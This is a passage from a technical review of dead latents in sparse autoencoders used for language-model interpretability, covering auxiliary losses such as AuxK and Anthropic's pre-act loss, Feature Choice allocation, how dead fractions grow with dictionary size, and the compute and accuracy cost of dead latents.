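Latent A points in exactly the direction the reconstruction is missing, and its pre-activation almost triples. It still doesn't fire on this input, because the live latent's value, 3, is higher. On a similar input, (1.5, 2), A's pre-activation rises from 1.0 to about 2.2 and the live latent's value is only 1.5, so A fires. From then on, it also gets the ordinary gradient.

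Latent B increases the error, so AuxK lowers its pre-activation. After one step the pre-activation is negative, and B no longer gets any gradient from this input. An auxiliary loss like this revives dead latents selectively, and can push some of them further from activating.

### Latents that a ReLU cuts off

Latent C gets no gradient, even though its decoder direction matches the error well. Its pre-activation is slightly negative, so the ReLU sets its auxiliary value to zero and blocks the gradient, just as in the main part of the autoencoder. Without the ReLU, C would get an upward push of 2.95, the largest of the three.

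For the main TopK selection, Gao and colleagues found that adding a ReLU made no visible difference to training, because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive. The same holds for AuxK only while there are many dead latents. In a centred dictionary with a million dead latents, hundreds of thousands have a positive pre-activation on any given token, so the top 512 are all positive. With only a few hundred dead latents left, AuxK selects all of them, including those with negative pre-activations. If a large mean offset keeps a latent's pre-activation negative on every input, AuxK with a ReLU never gives that latent a gradient.

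*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of vision-language models to their training data, replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary path with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. In a synthetic check with latents whose pre-activations were always negative, the ordinary ReLU gave them no gradient, as the algebra predicts. The check doesn't measure how many latents the leaky ReLU revives in practice.

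*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) drops the ReLU from the auxiliary path and uses the raw pre-activations. It also flags a latent as dead sooner, after it has been inactive for 100 training steps on GPT-2 or 1,000 on the language model Mistral.

Raw pre-activations also have a drawback. They can be negative, so the auxiliary loss can push a dead latent further from firing. Suppose a fourth dead latent has the decoder direction (0, −1) and a pre-activation of −1 on the input above. Its auxiliary output is (0, 1), which covers half of the error. If it were the only latent selected, the loss would push its pre-activation down to −2, where the fit is perfect. But the main autoencoder never uses negative values, so this would improve only the auxiliary reconstruction. The leaky version has the same flaw.

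### Raising the pre-activations directly

Anthropic took a simpler approach in its January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU autoencoders. The recipe adds what Anthropic calls the pre-act loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; \theta_i - a_i)\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold and $\lambda_P$ is $3 \times 10^{-6}$. (The published formula has the latent's output in place of $a_i$. That can hardly be what Anthropic runs, since the output of a silent latent is always zero and would pass no gradient to the encoder.) On every token where the latent doesn't fire, the gradient for its pre-activation is

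$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_P}{\partial a_i} = -\lambda_P\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

This upward push is the same however far the latent lies below its threshold, so latents with very negative pre-activations still receive it. The loss also lowers the threshold. It applies to every latent on every token where that latent is inactive, so it needs no window and no list of dead latents.

The pre-act loss also pushes healthy latents to fire on the wrong tokens, but its weight is too small for this to do much harm. With Anthropic's default sparsity weight of 20, the sparsity penalty pushes a weakly firing latent down with a strength of about $80\,\lVert v_i \rVert$ each time it fires. Ignoring reconstruction error, this balances the upward push from the pre-act loss when the latent fires about once in 25 million tokens. The pre-act loss therefore matters mostly for latents that are dead or nearly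 dead. Earlier in training, it also affects latents that fire somewhat more often, because the sparsity weight rises from zero.

Adam rescales the gradient, as it does with AuxK, so the small weight doesn't make revival slow. A dead latent's offset $b_i$ rises by roughly one learning rate per step. At Anthropic's default learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a latent 1 unit below its threshold would need about 5,000 steps to reach it if only the offset changed.

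Unlike the other two losses, this one does not depend on the reconstruction error. It moves the encoder directions of all dead latents the same way, towards the average activation. A revived latent starts with the decoder direction it had when it died, and ordinary training can make it useful only after it revives. Anthropic says it found the loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features", but it did not test most parts of the recipe separately and published no counts of dead latents with and without the loss.

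### Tests with the loss switched on and off

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with AuxK alone, tied initialization alone, both, or neither. Each autoencoder had 2 million latents, with 32 firing per token. With neither measure, up to 90% of the latents were dead. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. They attribute most of the reduction to the combination, and say that AuxK removes almost all dead latents by the end of training. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 with both measures, 7% of the latents were dead.

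The early spike may partly reflect how they count dead latents. No latent can count as dead before about step 76, so those that stopped firing in the first few steps are all counted as dead at about the same time. AuxK has nothing to act on until then, so it can revive these latents but cannot prevent them from dying.

Dead latents also revived in the run with tied initialization but no AuxK. These latents received no direct gradient, so they must have revived because the input bias changed or the live latents' values fell. The revivals in the runs that used AuxK therefore cannot all be attributed to AuxK.

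AuxK reaches many dead latents. If 1.8 million latents are dead and AuxK selects 512 per token, the average dead latent is selected about 37 times per batch. By comparison, if all 2 million latents were alive, the average one would fire only about twice per batch.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that, without an auxiliary loss, 61% to 83% of a standard encoder's 16,384 latents were dead in three layers of Qwen3-8B after 50 million tokens, and 54% to 69% in three layers of Gemma 2 2B. With the loss, almost none were dead. The Qwen comparison is not matched, because the runs with the loss used 65,536 latents, but a larger dictionary would normally have more dead latents.

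*Size Doesn't Matter* mainly tests a different encoder, which scores latents by cosine similarity so that the length of the activation has less influence. On Gemma, this encoder had at most 0.1% dead latents without any auxiliary loss. On Qwen, it cut the dead fraction from 78% to 28% in layer 27 but only from 83% to 72% in layer 18. With the auxiliary loss, both encoders had hardly any dead latents and reconstructed about equally well, so someone who always trains with AuxK would not notice that the standard encoder leaves most of its latents dead without it.

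In *Explanations that Transfer*, the study of medical search, AuxK worked better in the sparser of two settings. With 64 of the 9,216 latents firing, it cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. With 128 firing, it cut the average from 1,296 to 184. The results varied a lot between the three random seeds, and the 95% interval around the 38 is plus or minus 116. Without any auxiliary loss, letting 256 latents fire instead of 64 reduced the count from 2,713 to 374.

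### Slow recovery in very sparse autoencoders

Auxiliary losses work least well when few latents can fire. *SynthSAEBench* shows this on artificial data built from 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are active in each sample. It trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at an average of 15 to 45 firing latents per sample (the L0), with five random seeds per setting. The BatchTopK autoencoders used AuxK, with a weight that shrinks when few latents are dead, but the number of dead latents still rose at an L0 of 15.

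Some of these were the very rarely firing latents that *SynthSAEBench* attributes to poor local minima. It is implausible that they represent very rare concepts, as they might on text, because even the rarest features in the benchmark are active in roughly one sample in 2,000. The benchmark also has four features for every latent, so there is plenty to learn. AuxK keeps giving these latents gradient because they are flagged as dead for most of training, but this is evidently not enough.

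The problem was worse in Matryoshka autoencoders. The benchmark's version has nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and each must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the error of the full dictionary. Suppose the first 128 latents leave 60% of the variance unexplained and the full dictionary leaves 10%. AuxK would train a dead latent among the first 128 to fit the remaining 10%, even though it is needed to reduce the 60%.

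The adapted loss computes a separate term for each nested dictionary of size $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = \min\!\left(\frac{|D_m|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\, 1\right)\,\lVert (x - \hat{x}_m) - \hat{r}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $D_m$ is the set of dead latents that belong to this dictionary but not to the next smaller one. The vector $\hat{r}_m$ is the combined output of the latents in $D_m$ with the largest pre-activations. This loss left fewer dead latents than standard AuxK, especially at low L0, but did not eliminate them.

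By contrast, ReLU autoencoders in the same benchmark had no trouble with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as the sparsity penalty rose gradually. JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* measured how much data TopK autoencoders trained with AuxK need before 90% of their latents are alive. The autoencoders had 2,048 to 16,384 latents and $k$ from 16 to 256. They were trained on 2.39 billion activation vectors from 40 years of weather data, each used once. The data needed followed an approximate power law in $k$, and larger dictionaries needed more. The fit excludes runs that never reached 90%, so it underestimates the data needed at small $k$.

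A rough estimate suggests why a low $k$ slows AuxK down. If an activation has length 1 and $k$ latents with perpendicular decoder directions share it equally, each has a value of $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.06 for $k = 256$ and 0.25 for $k = 16$. AuxK spreads the error over 512 dead latents. If the error has length 0.5, an equal share gives each a value of about 0.02. A dead latent that reached this value would still have to become about 3 times stronger to fire at $k = 256$, and 11 times stronger at $k = 16$. In practice the shares are uneven, and some dead latents do fire again. A smaller $k_{\text{aux}}$ would give each selected latent a larger share, and the weather paper lists $k_{\text{aux}}$ and the weight of the loss as settings that might help.

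The paper's formula for the auxiliary output also adds back the input bias, which is the mistake that *A note on ghost grads* describes. If the code matches the formula, this may have slowed recovery as well.

### A share of the firing budget for every latent

Feature Choice autoencoders make an auxiliary loss unnecessary by changing which latents fire. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats sparsity as a budget of firings to distribute over a batch. Whereas TopK selects $k$ latents for each token, Feature Choice makes each latent fire on a fixed number of tokens, the ones where its pre-activation is largest.

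The table shows the pre-activations of three latents on three tokens, with a budget of three firings.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

TopK with $k = 1$ selects latent 1 on every token, so the other two get no gradient. Feature Choice with one token per latent selects latent 1 on the first token, latent 2 on the second and latent 3 on the third. All three get a gradient, but latent 3 matches the third token only half as well as latent 1 does.

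Equal shares turned out to be a poor choice. Ayonrinde found that the firing rates in OpenAI's published autoencoders closely follow a Zipf distribution, like word frequencies in English, in which a few latents fire very often and most fire rarely. Feature Choice therefore ranks the latents by how often they fire and gives the latent with rank $i$ a number of tokens

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

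with $\alpha$ about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8 for GPT-2 small. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weight of AuxK.) The unequal shares recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal ones.

Training has two phases. In the first, the autoencoder keeps the largest pre-activations in the whole batch, as BatchTopK does, and uses AuxK plus a second auxiliary loss that applies the same formula to "dying" latents. Ayonrinde defines these as latents in the least active quarter that also fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for their rank. The second loss is meant to help latents before they die and to keep supporting those that have just revived. The second phase switches to Feature Choice and drops both losses.

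In dictionaries of about 6,000 latents, Feature Choice and TopK with AuxK both left no latents dead, compared with 9% for standard ReLU autoencoders and 5.1% for a version with resampling. Ayonrinde also lists 0% dead for dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents, although the experiments described go only up to 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of GPT-2's activations.

The guarantee depends on the batch size. Ayonrinde's procedure rounds each share down to a whole number, so a rare latent whose share is below one token doesn't fire. With batches of 1,536 tokens and 24,576 latents, the rarest latent's share is about 1.5 tokens, which is just enough. With 34 million latents and 300 firing per token, a batch would need about 1.7 million tokens to give every latent one token. Ayonrinde advises using batches large enough for each latent to fire every few batches.

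Guaranteed firing also conflicts with representing rare concepts. If a concept appears once in 10 million tokens, a latent that must fire once in every 1,536 tokens will fire about 6,500 times on other tokens for each time the concept appears. Ayonrinde suggests replacing the batch rule with a fixed threshold after training, so that the autoencoder can process single texts. That would remove many forced firings, but some latents might then never fire.

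### Whether revived latents are meaningful

The counts above do not show that revived latents have learned anything. Ayonrinde suspects that many latents revived by AuxK remain underused, and added the second auxiliary loss for that reason. As evidence that Feature Choice makes better use of them, the paper reports that its reconstructions preserve more of the language model's performance at the same sparsity. That result is for the whole dictionary, so it does not test whether the formerly dead latents are interpretable.

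*SynthSAEBench* can test directly whether latents are meaningful, because the true features are known. Its adapted loss for Matryoshka autoencoders reduced the number of dead latents, raised the latents' average F1 score, and brought their directions closer to the true features. So at least some of the extra live latents detect something real. However, a latent that never fires has an F1 score of zero, so even mediocre revived latents would raise the average.

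In the same benchmark, Matching Pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents, but many of the latents matched the true features poorly. These autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose decoder direction best matches the remaining reconstruction error. A latent that fits the error is therefore selected in the main reconstruction, without any auxiliary loss. The autoencoders had the lowest reconstruction error of all the designs, but their latents scored poorly on F1 and on similarity to the true features because the autoencoders fitted the accidental overlap between feature directions.

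In *Size Doesn't Matter*, both encoders kept at least 99% of their latents alive with the auxiliary loss, and the variance they explained differed by at most 0.4%. But the cosine-scored encoder did 14.6% better at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a given concept. On attention outputs, latents kept alive by AuxK reduced the error less, on average, than latents initialized in the subspace where the activations vary.

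None of these studies ran the direct test of marking the latents that AuxK revives during training and having raters compare them blind with latents that never died.

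## How the dead fraction grows with dictionary size

In most published comparisons, larger dictionaries have a larger share of dead latents. For example, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the same sparsity weight, and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

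The number of live latents still rose, from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million to 11.7 million, so the extra latents were not all wasted. Both increases roughly fit a power law in which the number of live latents grows as $n^{0.7}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so each doubling of the dictionary gave about 60% more live latents. Three rounded percentages are not enough to establish such a law.

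These autoencoders used Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which had earlier succeeded in keeping latents alive. That success did not fully carry over to Claude 3 Sonnet, where 35% of latents were dead at a dictionary size of 4 million. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training procedures might lower the dead fractions.

A month later, Gao and colleagues reported a much lower fraction over the same window, with 7% of latents dead in their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which is twice the size.

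### Dead fractions in other dictionaries

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 give counts of dead latents for smaller dictionaries. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders of three sizes on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. *ELROND* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on gradients from an image diffusion model, all for the concept "monster".

Two other papers used architectures related to the sparse autoencoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders, which use one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several training checkpoints of a model.

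In the table, a dash marks a detail that the paper does not give alongside its count.

| Source | Trained on | Latents | Dead | Training data | Counted over | Measures against dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1M / 4M / 34M | 2% / 35% / 65% | unpublished | 10M tokens | tied start, rising penalty |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16M | 7% | 40 billion tokens | 10M tokens | tied start, AuxK |
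| *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 attention output | 16,384 / 32,768 / 65,536 | 85% / 90% / 94% | – | 10M tokens | – |
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 4,096 / 16,384 / 65,536 | 38% / 59% / 78% | – | evaluation set | – |
| *ELROND* | diffusion-model gradients | 2,048 / 16,384 / 65,536 | 27% / 73% / 86% | 50,000 inputs | the same inputs | – |
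| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | a language model's MLP | 1M | over 70% | – | 200,000 tokens | – |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | language-model checkpoints | 16,384 (three crosscoders) | 0.05% / 0.07% / 2.6% | 400 million tokens | validation set | rising penalty |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 0% | 500 million tokens | – | tied start, AuxK |

The effect of dictionary size is visible within a row but mostly not between rows. The transcoder count covers only a fiftieth of the 10 million tokens used for other counts, so it includes many more latents that fire rarely but aren't dead. The activations can also matter more than size. Using identical autoencoders, Simon and colleagues found a wider gap in the dead fraction between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 than Anthropic found between its smallest and largest dictionaries.

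The effect of sparsity can also be mistaken for an effect of dictionary size. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for cross-layer transcoders, shows dead latents accumulating in a GPT-2 transcoder of fixed size. As the sparsity weight rose, L0 fell by a factor of about a thousand, to 10, and the number of dead latents grew. A fair comparison of sizes therefore has to hold L0 roughly constant. In the table, the Gemma figures all have an L0 of about 20 firing latents per token, and the Llama figures all have an L0 of 32.

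In all four rows that cover several sizes, the number of live latents grows with the dictionary, but more slowly. On Gemma it grew from about 2,500 to 14,400 as the dictionary grew 16-fold, and on the Llama attention output it grew from about 2,500 to 3,900 as the dictionary grew 4-fold. *Size Doesn't Matter* found the same pattern on a different layer of Qwen3-8B, where tripling the dictionary at the same L0 raised the dead fraction from 77% to 89%.

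The large open collections could provide a much better comparison. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 to 1 million latents for each of five Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* plots how often the latents fire over 51 million tokens, but does not report the dead fraction for each size. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) includes autoencoders in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The weights of both collections are public, so anyone with enough computing power could count the dead latents at every size over the same text.

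### The counting window and rare latents

Part of the increase comes from the way researchers count dead latents. If $L_0$ latents fire per token in a dictionary of size $n$, the average latent fires on a fraction $L_0/n$ of tokens, so it fires less often in a sample of fixed length as the dictionary grows. With 32 latents firing per token, an average latent fires about 300 times in 10 million tokens in a dictionary of 1 million, but only about 19 times in a dictionary of 16 million. Many latents fire far less often than the average, so some that still fire occasionally can be counted as dead because they don't fire in the sample.

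Ayonrinde's Zipf curve for OpenAI's autoencoders gives a rough idea of how uneven the rates are. On that curve, the latent with rank $i$ fires on a fraction of tokens

$$p_i = \frac{\text{L0}}{H\,(i + 6.8)}$$

where $H$ is the number that makes all the rates add up to L0. If firings are independent, the share of working latents that stay silent through a sample of $N$ tokens is the average of $e^{-p_i N}$ over the dictionary. The table gives this share for a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column assumes that firings come in runs of ten.

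| Latents | L0 of 32 | L0 of 300 | L0 of 100, in runs of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 4 million | 0.04% | about 0 | 5% |
| 16 million | 10% | about 0 | 38% |
| 34 million | 27% | 0.04% | 58% |

By these estimates, if OpenAI's autoencoder had an L0 of about 32, the 7% of its latents counted as dead could all be working latents that rarely fire.

Templeton and colleagues report only that L0 was below 300 for Anthropic's dictionaries at every size. At 34 million latents, the window could account for almost none of the 65% or for most of it, depending on L0 and on whether the sample kept neighbouring tokens together. At 4 million, even the least favourable column gives only 5%, while they measured 35%, so most of the dead latents in that dictionary were probably not just rare ones. However, the curve comes from autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and in a dictionary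 with more very rare latents, more would fail to fire within the window.

### Fewer training tokens for each latent

Over a training run of $T$ tokens, the average latent fires L0$\,\times T/n$ times, so it has fewer chances to learn when the dictionary grows faster than the training data.

In practice, the dictionary grows faster than the number of training tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs before its reconstruction error stops improving grows with the number of latents $n$, as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At these rates, a dictionary 1,024 times larger, with 16 million latents instead of 16,000, needs 64 to 91 times as many tokens. The average latent then fires a sixteenth to an eleventh as many times over the whole run. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must break down eventually, because the number of tokens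 from which each latent gets gradient would approach zero.

Reconstruction error can level off long before rare latents have finished learning, because a latent that fires on one token in 10 million has almost no effect on the average error.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a stricter rule. If a feature must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn it, the data needed to learn $N$ features grows in proportion to $N$. A dictionary whose training data grows as $n^{0.65}$ could then learn only about $n^{0.65}$ features. That is close to the $n^{0.7}$ growth in Anthropic's live latents, but Anthropic has not published how many tokens it trained each dictionary on, so the match may be a coincidence.

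The usual way of allocating compute makes the shortage worse. Templeton and colleagues found that, for the lowest loss at a given compute budget, the number of latents should grow somewhat faster than the number of training steps. They used this rule to set the length of the 34-million-latent run. Google's budgets are even more uneven. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, *Gemma Scope* used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries of 16,000 latents and 16 billion for dictionaries of a million. The larger dictionaries have 64 times as many latents but only 4 times as much data, so at the same L0 their average latent fires a sixteenth as many times during training.

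Larger dictionaries also need lower learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making a dictionary 64 times larger lowers the limit by a factor of 8. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for every size may therefore end up with more dead latents in its largest dictionaries simply because the updates overshoot. Templeton and colleagues lowered the rate for larger compute budgets. McDougall and colleagues used one rate for all sizes in *Gemma Scope 2*, which is harmless if that rate is low enough for the largest dictionary.

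A mean offset also contributes to dead latents under TopK, because increasing the dictionary size while keeping $k$ fixed raises the cutoff a latent must exceed to fire.

### Failed training or too few features

A high dead fraction in a large dictionary has two possible explanations. The activations may contain features that the autoencoder hasn't learned because training failed to assign the dead latents to them, in which case better training methods are needed. Or the data may contain too few learnable features to occupy every latent, in which case the dictionary should be smaller or the dataset larger.

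In *ELROND*, 551 of the 2,048 latents (27%) in the smallest dictionary never fired, yet a dictionary of 65,536 latents trained on the same 50,000 inputs had 9,228 live ones. The small dictionary cannot have run out of directions to use, so training must have failed to use the idle latents. *ELROND* concludes that the smallest dictionary is the most efficient because most added capacity goes unused. That is reasonable advice for its purpose, but it doesn't explain why so many latents in the smallest dictionary were dead.

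The same argument applies to Claude 3 Sonnet. The 4-million-latent dictionary had about 1.5 million dead latents, while the 34-million-latent dictionary had 9 million more live ones. The evidence is weaker here because the larger autoencoder may have trained on more data, and some of its features may have appeared too rarely in the smaller run.

OpenAI's 7% dead fraction supports the same conclusion. With tied initialization and AuxK, about 15 million latents kept firing on a production model, so 12 million is not a natural limit for models of this kind. Without these two measures, up to 90% of 2 million latents were dead on GPT-2 small. The comparison with Anthropic is loose, though, because the two groups used different models, layers, activation functions and possibly amounts of data. OpenAI's largest run also stopped before convergence.

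A live latent may not represent a distinct feature. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" latent in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a warning in the *Gemma Scope* release that many of the release's latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

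A dictionary with no dead latents may still miss features it could have learned. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, the cosine-scored encoder identified known concepts better than the standard one even when neither had any dead latents. Most of that advantage came from features that the standard encoder never learned. Many of the standard encoder's latents instead responded mainly to the length of the activation vector.

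### The missing London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their dictionary had latents for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet could recall. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary. They suggest that larger autoencoders might extract the missing features.

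About 22 million latents were dead, so a shortage of latents cannot explain why the boroughs were missing. Their absence makes it hard to argue that the dictionary covered everything the model represents. Adding more latents would help only if more of them stayed alive.

The result doesn't show that training failed to find an existing borough direction, because the model may represent some boroughs by combining broader features, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would specify New York City. The search method may also have missed some latents. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase naming the concept and examined only the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token, so a borough latent that ranked sixth would count as missing. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater decided whether the concept was central to it.

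### Where features do run out

Transcoders give the clearest sign that the supply of features is limited. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many latents closely match individual neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. The number of these "neuron features" rises with dictionary size $n$, then levels off at about $n = 20{,}480$, twice the number of neurons. In larger dictionaries, their share of the latents falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, as it must if their number is fixed.

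The same paper checked which latents reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In dictionaries of 262,000 latents, about 21,000 (8%) reappeared in the paper's own TopK transcoder and about 67,000 (26%) in a JumpReLU transcoder. Most latents may depend on the seed because many are arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations, or because training was poor. This result alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

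*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* includes a more extreme case. When about 640 latents fired per token on Gemma, the number of live latents stayed near 1,100 at all three dictionary sizes, so the dead fraction rose from 74% to 98%. The dead latents were surplus because the live ones left almost nothing to reconstruct, with a squared error of 0.12 to 0.26 compared with 2.7 to 3.3 in the sparse runs. However, a sparser code for the same activations kept up to 14,400 latents alive.

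The paper's own activation function raised the share of live latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary from 76% to 97% at an L0 of about 38, but the error stayed at 2.62. Either the revived latents fired too rarely to affect the average, or they added little to what the other latents already reconstructed. In the 65,536-latent dictionary, the same function raised the live share only from 27% to 28%.

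On the evidence so far, failed training is the better explanation for most dead latents in the dictionaries that language-model researchers typically use, because changing the training method or the encoder often revives most of them without adding data. But the explanations can be hard to separate. For example, in the sparsest weather-model autoencoders, a larger dictionary did not measurably lower the error on new data. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* suggests that this may be because those autoencoders never revived their dead latents.

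For very rare concepts, failed training becomes harder to distinguish from too little data. Templeton and colleagues checked their three dictionaries for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The chance that a dictionary had a latent for a concept rose above 50% once the concept's frequency in the training data reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. OpenAI's run of 40 billion tokens, among the largest published, would contain such a concept only about 40 times.

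## What dead latents cost at production scale

If most dead latents in large dictionaries come from failed training, researchers are wasting capacity that they could have used. The dead latents take up computing time and memory, and the dictionary is less accurate than it would be if they were active.

### The step that dead latents still slow down

The autoencoder has to compute all $n$ pre-activations to determine which latents fire on a token. Each is a dot product over $d$ entries, with one multiplication and one addition per entry, so the encoder needs about $2dn$ operations per token. A latent that never fires takes as much encoder compute as one that fires constantly.

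The later steps only involve latents that fire, but a simple implementation processes every latent and spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that skip the zeros. The table gives the approximate operations per token when $k$ latents fire.

| Step | Simple version | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | $2dn$ | $2dn$ |
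| Reconstruction | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the latents' values | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the decoder weights | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the encoder weights | $2dn$ | $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the input bias | $2dn$ | $2dn$ once per batch |

The last step needs only one product per batch because they sum the pre-activation gradients over all tokens before multiplying by the encoder weights. That leaves one of the six large products per token, so they put the theoretical gain at up to sixfold. In practice, they found that computing the pre-activations takes much of the computation, and storing them takes much of the memory. Without all their systems work, training at the largest sizes could be ten times slower.

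Their 16-million-latent autoencoder did not fit on one GPU, so they split it into 512 shards of about 33,000 latents each. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations across all shards, so the shards must exchange their largest candidates. To limit traffic, each shard sends at most about twice its average share. Two standard ways of spreading a network over many GPUs did not apply because an autoencoder has so few layers. Large batches reduced communication overhead.

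With 7% of latents dead, the equivalent of 36 of the 512 shards computed pre-activations that never contributed to a reconstruction. With 65% dead, the equivalent would have been 333 shards. A training run could stop computing pre-activations for dead latents, but then those latents could never revive, and AuxK would lack the pre-activations it uses.

### The bill for 22 million dead latents

The 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 21.8 million dead latents. Anthropic has not published the width of the model's activations, so the following estimates assume 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. Every estimate except the memory for pre-activations is proportional to this width.

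Each latent has 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights, so the dead latents have about 179 billion weights in total. At two bytes each, these take up roughly 360 GB. Training needs more memory because Adam stores two running averages for every weight, and Gao and colleagues also keep a moving average of the weights themselves. At four bytes per value, these three copies add 2.1 TB, for a total of 2.5 TB. Storing the dead latents and these copies would take more than 30 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

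For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the dead latents' pre-activations take up another 179 GB of memory at two bytes each, unless the software processes the batch in pieces.

The dead latents add about 179 billion encoder operations per token. A language model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so this is comparable to running one with 89 billion parameters. Anthropic has not said how many tokens it used, but over 40 billion tokens, the length of OpenAI's largest run, the total would be $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 5,000 hours, which would cost $15,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Without sparse kernels, the cost would be up to six times higher.

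This is a small sum for a large AI company, although the actual cost is higher because some GPUs sit idle while others finish and researchers usually train many autoencoders to find good settings. Memory is the more serious constraint because it determines how many GPUs a run needs at once.

The same compute could also have been used for longer training. Templeton and colleagues note that compute scales with the number of latents times the number of steps, so a dictionary of 12 million latents could have trained on almost three times as much data with the same compute. In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic mentions cases in which halving the number of latents and training for twice as long reduced L0 by 30% and changed the error by less than 1%. This is an improvement, since fewer latents describe each activation with about the same error. However, a 12-million-latent dictionary would probably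 also have had many dead latents, since 35% were dead in the one with 4 million.

### Estimating the lost accuracy

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts reconstruction error from the number of latents and the number that fire. For TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, it is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it comes from parts of the activations with little structure, such as noise.

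At $k = 32$, the first term is proportional to $n^{-0.163}$, so doubling the dictionary lowers it by about 11%. If we assume that a dictionary with $m$ live latents is exactly as good as one of size $m$ with none dead, then having only 35% of latents alive raises the first term by 19%, since $0.35^{-0.163} = 1.19$. The total error rises by only about 6%, from 0.288 to 0.305, because the second term accounts for about two thirds of it.

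| Dead fraction, 34 million latents | Rise in the part that depends on $n$ | Rise in total error |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 35% | 7% | 2% |
| 65% | 19% | 6% |
| 90% | 45% | 14% |

The formula describes autoencoders trained until the error stops improving. Anthropic's autoencoder used ReLU on a different model, and its L0 may have been well above 32. At $k = 128$, the part that depends on $n$ would rise by 26% but the total by only 5%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on $k$.

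### Does the number of live latents determine the error?

The attention-output autoencoders in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* allow a rough test of the assumption. In each pair, one autoencoder had no protection against dead latents and the other used AuxK, which left at most 1% dead. The prediction comes from applying OpenAI's formula to the two counts of live latents, with $n = 32{,}768$ and $k = 50$.

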